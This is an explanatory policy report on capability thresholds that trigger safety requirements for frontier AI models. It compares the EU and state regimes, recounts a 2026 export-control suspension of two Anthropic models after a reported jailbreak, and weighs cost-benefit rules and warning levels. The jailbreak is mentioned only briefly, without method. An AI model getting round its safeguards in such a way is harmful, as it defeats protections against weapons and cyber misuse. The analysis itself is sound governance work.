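| If a model reaches one | Developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | Developer must follow its published framework | Developer must follow its published framework |
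| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to restricting what developers may do once a model crosses a threshold. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others, and state in advance which levels of risk they would accept, with a margin for error. If they judge a model's risk unacceptable, they may not continue to develop, sell or use the model until they have reduced the risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever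 is higher.

The Code is the only one of the three regimes that requires companies to predict when they will cross a threshold, as well as respond once they do. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They may also draw on surveys and forecasts made with other developers.

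SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds, assesses models against them and reduces the risks, and then to follow that framework. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because developers set their own thresholds, a company could comply by publishing a weak threshold and following it.

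The law defines the catastrophic risks that a framework must address. They include a model giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These figures measure the harm rather than the capability that would make it feasible. Because the definition covers cyberattacks, Anthropic has legal duties on cyber risk even though its main policy has no cyber category. Williams and Freund note that the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations.

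OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. To know what OpenAI must do after a finding, readers therefore have to separate its legal duties from its voluntary commitments.

New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. Its RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The final version adds a state office to oversee developers and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

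### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The strongest government intervention of 2026 used export controls, which were not designed for this purpose. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

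The Commerce Department based its letter on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item.

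The letter did not explain the specific concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Outside testers and government bodies had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities.

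The government gave a different account. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the company's unwillingness to address the concerns had damaged trust. It is difficult to judge between the two accounts because the official was anonymous, Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw, and the government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* discussed it.

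The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before claimed that export controls covered a model itself, rather than its weights or source code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

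The government reversed the order in stages. On June 26 it let certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days, it ended the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

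Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This figure does not measure how well the model resists other techniques.

A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards apparently triggered the suspension, rather than a new finding about the model's ability. A forecaster could therefore have predicted its test scores perfectly without foreseeing the suspension. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish a control based on technical parameters, so developers would know in advance which models concern the government.

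## Whether thresholds should trigger safety requirements

When the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had published no rule that Anthropic could have followed to avoid the suspension. Governments or companies could publish capability triggers in advance, which are rules that require a developer to hold back a model that crosses a capability threshold until certain safeguards are in place. These triggers make sense for rare and severe attacks, provided that developers act on reasonable suspicion of danger instead of waiting for proof.

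### The case for a capability trigger

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) makes an early and detailed case for tying safety requirements to capability thresholds. Its main example is a model that can talk someone through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The user in this example has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if it gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. Its developer may then release it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

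If capability thresholds trigger safety requirements, the requirements depend on how dangerous a model is rather than how large it is. A model that excels at biology might face restrictions that a much larger model with poor biology skills would not. Developers of weaker models pay only for testing. Such a rule can also appeal to people who disagree about the pace of AI progress. Those who expect dangerous models soon also expect the safeguards to apply soon, and sceptics expect to pay for little beyond testing.

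Thresholds also let companies commit to safety requirements before commercial pressure peaks. Once a model is finished, every week of delay costs revenue, so managers have a strong reason to decide that the risk is acceptable. With an early commitment, engineers also know what to build. Anthropic says that it developed better classifiers because of its triggers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

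But a company can rewrite its own commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie paper, later led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, which dropped the implied promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although it was easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He had argued in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that regulation would be necessary. The 2026 change supports that view, so the argument for committing early is stronger for triggers in law than for triggers in company policy.

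Triggers also suit some harms better than others. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends them for dangers that people can prevent in advance, and suggests that harms which build up over many small incidents may be easier to handle by responding as they occur. A trigger is therefore a good fit for an engineered epidemic but a poor one for phishing, which accounts for much of the estimated harm from AI-assisted cybercrime.

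### Thresholds that tests cannot locate

Anthropic gave up part of its old system because it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its test results no longer make a strong case that the risk is either low or high. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted by Zhang). Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also said that a credible baseline for uplift is hard to set because biological data are uncertain and much laboratory skill is tacit.

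A trigger can work without certainty if it specifies what to do in doubtful cases. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were necessary, and later judged the burden on the company reasonable. Uncertainty was a bigger problem for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped to use each threshold crossing to convince governments and other companies to act, but found that its own doubts weakened its case. If a law required precautions in doubtful cases, they would apply without anyone having to win that argument each time.

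Researchers can also study a threshold before any model reaches it. The Carnegie paper suggests a trial in which a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by text chat. If the novices fail even with the expert's help, a model that only matches the expert probably wouldn't enable them to succeed. If they succeed, researchers can use the conversations to identify which steps depend most on good advice and turn those steps into quick tests.

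### Uplift as a matter of degree

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's path to harm to a ladder. Each attacker already has some rungs, AI adds others, and some are still missing. A model therefore helps some attackers more than others, and no single point separates safe models from dangerous ones.

Vague wording makes this problem worse. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that "many models already" met a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, because they gave "significant help". The company said this reading did not match the risks it was worried about.

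Laws often set thresholds on continuous quantities, such as drivers' blood alcohol levels. A threshold can be useful if it is in roughly the right place and everyone measures the same way. The Carnegie example comes closer to such a threshold than "significant help" does, because it specifies the user, the budget, the time and the chance of success. But with any single threshold, a tiny difference in a model's ability can bring a large change in safety requirements.

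Intermediate levels reduce that drawback. Anterola and colleagues propose adding such levels above their minimum cyber threshold and measuring the discovery of flaws separately from complete attacks, since the two abilities improve at different rates. By July 2026, a system of AI agents called TitanCA had found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. A single threshold for attacks on well-defended targets would not have triggered any safety requirements in that case. However, more levels mean more tests to maintain and more borderline cases to argue about.

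### Developers that grade themselves

If crossing a threshold brings heavy burdens, the developer has a reason to find that its model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because the old one discouraged it from declaring a crossing, which could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy attaches lighter duties to some thresholds, which gives the company less reason to avoid declaring a crossing but also means that a declaration does less to improve safety.

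Companies sometimes decide against their immediate interest, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra Critical and delayed it. But OpenAI had its safeguards ready within weeks, so its decision is weak evidence of how a company would judge a model whose safeguards would take a year to build.

Outside verification is better than trusting the company. Outsiders could already run the simulated attack on which Anterola and colleagues base their cyber threshold. Checking the safeguards is harder because auditors would need data mostly held by the company: how often impostors pass its identity checks, how often users evade its monitoring, how many accounts thieves take over, and how well it protects the model's weights. For risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company could ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that nobody who wants a low total can easily produce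 one.

Outside groups already test AI models for biological risks, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes gaps in this testing. Testers' access varies between developers, companies often define the scope of the tests, and nobody has to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model that it buys or deploys. It also proposes some liability protection for developers that submit their models and fix any problems found. These measures could influence companies that want government contracts, but they would have little effect on a foreign developer that releases its weights publicly.

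### Tools, combined systems and rivals

A trigger applies to a model, but attackers use a model together with other software. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that ability belongs to the whole system. They cite research in which one model's success rate varied about fourfold depending on the software around it. A developer's own test therefore gives only a lower bound on what attackers could do with the model.

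Someone who builds software around a model may have no duty to assess the result. European Commission guidance treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and adding software uses none. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) notes that without well-defined threat models, it is also unclear which specialised biological design tools should have restricted access or who should manage it.

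These gaps are reasons to widen the trigger rather than drop it. Developers can test a model with the best available tools, publish the test conditions, and repeat the test as tools improve. Riegler and colleagues themselves consider restrictions on models necessary, though not sufficient, and accept that a developer who cannot predict what others will get a model to do has good reason to limit access to it.

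Rivals are a more serious limit. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in hacking, so one company's safeguards mostly delay misuse. That delay can prevent a good deal of harm if software companies use it to find and patch flaws, but it only postpones the harm if nobody prepares.

### The cost of false alarms

Safeguards also block useful work, even when the model is dangerous. Suppose that out of a million requests on a sensitive topic, ten are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop about 5,010 requests, of which about 5,000 are legitimate. It inconveniences people such as vaccine researchers and security staff, whose work reduces the risks the classifier addresses. If blocked requests delay fixing a serious security flaw, the safeguard could add to the harm.

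If the developer has also misjudged the threshold and the model is harmless, no benefit offsets these drawbacks. Restricted access can also hold back technical progress. EBRC warns that it would create barriers for scientists who want to improve or build on a biological design tool.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged request. A user whose question goes to a weaker model, as with Fable 5, is harmed less than one whose question is refused. Vetted access gives professionals a way around the classifier, although it requires paperwork and may exclude people without a well-known employer. In his post for METR, Righetti argues that companies that deploy safeguards early can use customer feedback to reduce wrongful refusals. In the example above, cutting the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would spare 4,500 legitimate requests without letting through any more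 malicious ones.

### Other possible triggers

Lawmakers could tie requirements to something other than capability. Each alternative avoids some of the problems above and adds others.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Follows what the model can do | Tests are often inconclusive |
| Training compute | Developers know it before training begins | Misses ability gained after training |
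| Estimated risk | Takes account of attackers, access and defences | Estimates are very uncertain and easy to bias |
| Fixed date | Requires no tests | Comes too early or too late if progress defies the forecast |
| Being a frontier model | Developers gain nothing by denying that a model is dangerous | Burdens harmless models and misses dangerous ones behind the frontier |

Compute is easy to measure, but it is becoming a worse guide to ability. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives an example in which an ability requires 10²⁶ training calculations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try many answers. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the first model but not the second, although both have the same ability. Fine-tuning can also add skills using less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

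*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a compute trigger works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are harmless. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading training over many small clusters. It is also unclear where to set the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a threshold at the frontier may already miss dangerous models, while a lower one may burden harmless models. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a filter to decide which models deserve closer testing.

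A trigger based on estimated risk needs an agreed limit, which is difficult to set even in industries with good data. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable chance ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Many regulators in these industries set two limits, an approach that could help with ambiguous AI models. They forbid an activity if its risk is above the upper limit. If the risk is between the two, they require operators to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

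Fixed dates for safety requirements are simple, but forecasts of AI progress are poor and governments can move the dates. Riegler and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its AI Act duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. AI capabilities can also advance sooner than the dates anticipate, as hacking capabilities did in early 2026.

Requiring safeguards for every frontier model would remove most of the arguments about tests. Anthropic and OpenAI already come close to this in biology by applying safeguards to their leading models as a precaution. But the rule would not cover an open-weight model that matches last year's best closed model, because the frontier has since moved. To cover that model, the rule would have to name a fixed level of ability, which is a capability threshold.

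Compute thresholds, default safeguards and capability tests would work better together than any one of them would alone. Models above a compute threshold would have safeguards by default, and capability tests would determine whether a developer may relax them or must strengthen them. If the tests were inconclusive, the default safeguards would stay in place, which would give the developer a reason to improve the tests.

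### Acting on a probability

A simple rule can help to decide when safeguards are worth their cost. Act if

*p* × *H* > *C*

Safeguards are worth requiring when *p* is at least *C*/*H*, where *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* is the burden they impose, including the useful work they block.

Righetti estimates that AI which lowered two of the barriers to a biological attack would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. As a rough example, if one company's safeguards would avert a tenth of these deaths, and each death averted is valued at $10 million, *H* is $12 billion a year. The table shows how *H* changes with the assumptions.

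| Harm averted per year if the model has crossed | Cost of safeguards per year | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $300 million | 2.5% |
| $12 billion | $3 billion | 25% |
| $1.2 billion | $300 million | 25% |
| $1.2 billion | $3 billion | Never |

Under the rule, safeguards are justified long before there is proof of danger if the possible harm is much larger than their cost. Waiting for 95% certainty would be right only if the safeguards cost 95% as much as the harm they avert.

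The case for acting early is stronger still if the developer can remove the safeguards later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and a trial will show whether it has in six months. Using the figures in the first row, safeguards would cost $150 million over that time, and the expected loss without them would be $1.2 billion. If the trial shows that the model is below the threshold, the developer can drop the safeguards, having spent $150 million. If the developer instead waits for the result before adding safeguards, an attack could happen in the meantime, and adding them afterward would not undo the harm.

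A pause in development is much more expensive than a classifier, so it needs stronger evidence. If pausing cost $6 billion a year and averted the same $12 billion of harm, it would be worthwhile only above a probability of 50%. A single threshold should therefore not trigger every safeguard at once. Cheap, reversible measures can start at a low probability, and costly ones can wait until the evidence is better.

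The rule also shows why voluntary decisions may fall short. A company pays the full cost of its safeguards but suffers only part of the harm from an attack. If lawsuits and a damaged reputation would cost it 1% of the harm, its own *H* in the first row is $120 million. That is less than the $300 million cost of safeguards, so a company acting only in its own interest would never add them, even though society would gain from them at a probability of 2.5%.

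The weak point is *H*, because Righetti's range is so wide that the harm averted could be close to zero or more than ten times the central figure. Depending on how large a catastrophe they assume, people can justify almost any restriction or dismiss them all. The rule makes these assumptions explicit but doesn't determine which are correct.

### Releases that cannot be undone

Releasing a model's weights is riskier than hosting the model because the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that unprotected access would then cause $1.2 billion of harm a year. If the developer hosts the model and discovers and stops the harm after six months, the expected loss is $12 million. If it releases the weights and the harm continues for five years, the expected loss is $120 million. If both options bring the same benefit,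 the chance that the model has crossed the threshold would have to be 0.2% instead of 2% for releasing the weights to be equally justified.

Better evidence is also more useful before a developer releases a model's weights, because afterwards it comes too late to affect that decision. A developer can offer the model as a hosted service for some months, let outsiders test it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. But waiting delays the benefits of open weights, which help researchers and reduce dependence on a few companies. According to the Carnegie paper, some risks may justify safeguards on closed models without justifying the loss of these benefits.

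If another developer would release equally capable weights six months later anyway, withholding a model's weights prevents only six months of harm, and the expected saving falls from $120 million to $12 million. Each developer could then reason that its own release makes little difference. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A shared rule would avoid this, but only if it covered all the developers who could release such a model. Zhang notes that government bodies in the UK and the US recognise limits on open-weight release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to impose them.

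### Setting a warning level

A trigger can still fail if the safeguards take longer to build than the threshold takes to arrive. A warning level, set below the threshold, tells the developer when to start. Its distance from the threshold depends on how fast the ability grows and how much notice the developer needs:

warning level = threshold / 2^(notice needed / doubling time)

Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build safeguards once it learns that a model has passed a warning level. In the worst case, a model passes that level just after a test and the company finds out three months later, so the warning level has to come nine months before the threshold. If the ability doubles every eight months, the warning level has to be the threshold divided by 2^(9/8), or about 2.2. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the threshold has to be divided by about 3.8.

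The table uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for hacking ability and a third estimate, 2.9 months, which allows for attackers with larger token budgets.

| Doubling time | Tests every three months, six months to build | Monthly tests, six months to build | Tests every three months, safeguards already built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2 times below | 1.8 times below | 1.3 times below |
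| 4.7 months | 3.8 times below | 2.8 times below | 1.6 times below |
| 2.9 months | 8.6 times below | 5.3 times below | 2.0 times below |

If the threshold were a time horizon of eight hours, preparation would have to start when models reached a time horizon of about 3 hours 40 minutes, assuming the longest doubling time, or less than one hour, assuming the shortest.

Using an outdated trend can leave a company without safeguards when it needs them. For example, the company might set its warning level 2.2 times below the threshold because it expects the ability to double every eight months. If the ability actually doubles every 4.7 months, the model goes from the warning level to the threshold in 5.3 months. If the next test takes up three of those months, the company has 2.3 months to do six months' work, and it finishes its safeguards almost four months after the model reaches the threshold.

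Sudden jumps are a bigger problem. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have used up most of the nine months' notice. To allow for another jump of that size, a company that expects a doubling time of 4.7 months would have to start preparing when its models were still at less than a tenth of the threshold, so it would be preparing almost all the time.

### Building safeguards before trials demand them

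In his METR post, Righetti advises companies to have tested safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed. The last column of the table shows the benefit. Because the safeguards are already built, the company only has to allow for the gap between tests, and errors in the trend matter much less. Righetti separates the decision about when to start developing safeguards from the decision about when they must work reliably, which a single threshold tends to merge. Companies should also think in advance about which trial results would make them switch the safeguards on, so that they aren't deciding this with a finished model waiting for release.

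Early work can go to waste if the danger never comes or takes a different form from the one the company expected. The Carnegie paper partly addresses this problem by pointing out that many different threats call for the same protections, such as strong security for a model's weights, so these are likely to be useful even if the forecast is wrong. A classifier for one narrow kind of request is more likely to be wasted, but it costs far less than the months of delay a company faces if it has nothing ready.

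Preparing early matters most in biology, where a developer that waits for a numerical warning may never get one. The formula for a warning level works only for an ability that developers can measure on a steady scale and that grows at a known rate. Hacking time horizons roughly qualify, but scores on biological tests do not, because they now barely separate the best models.
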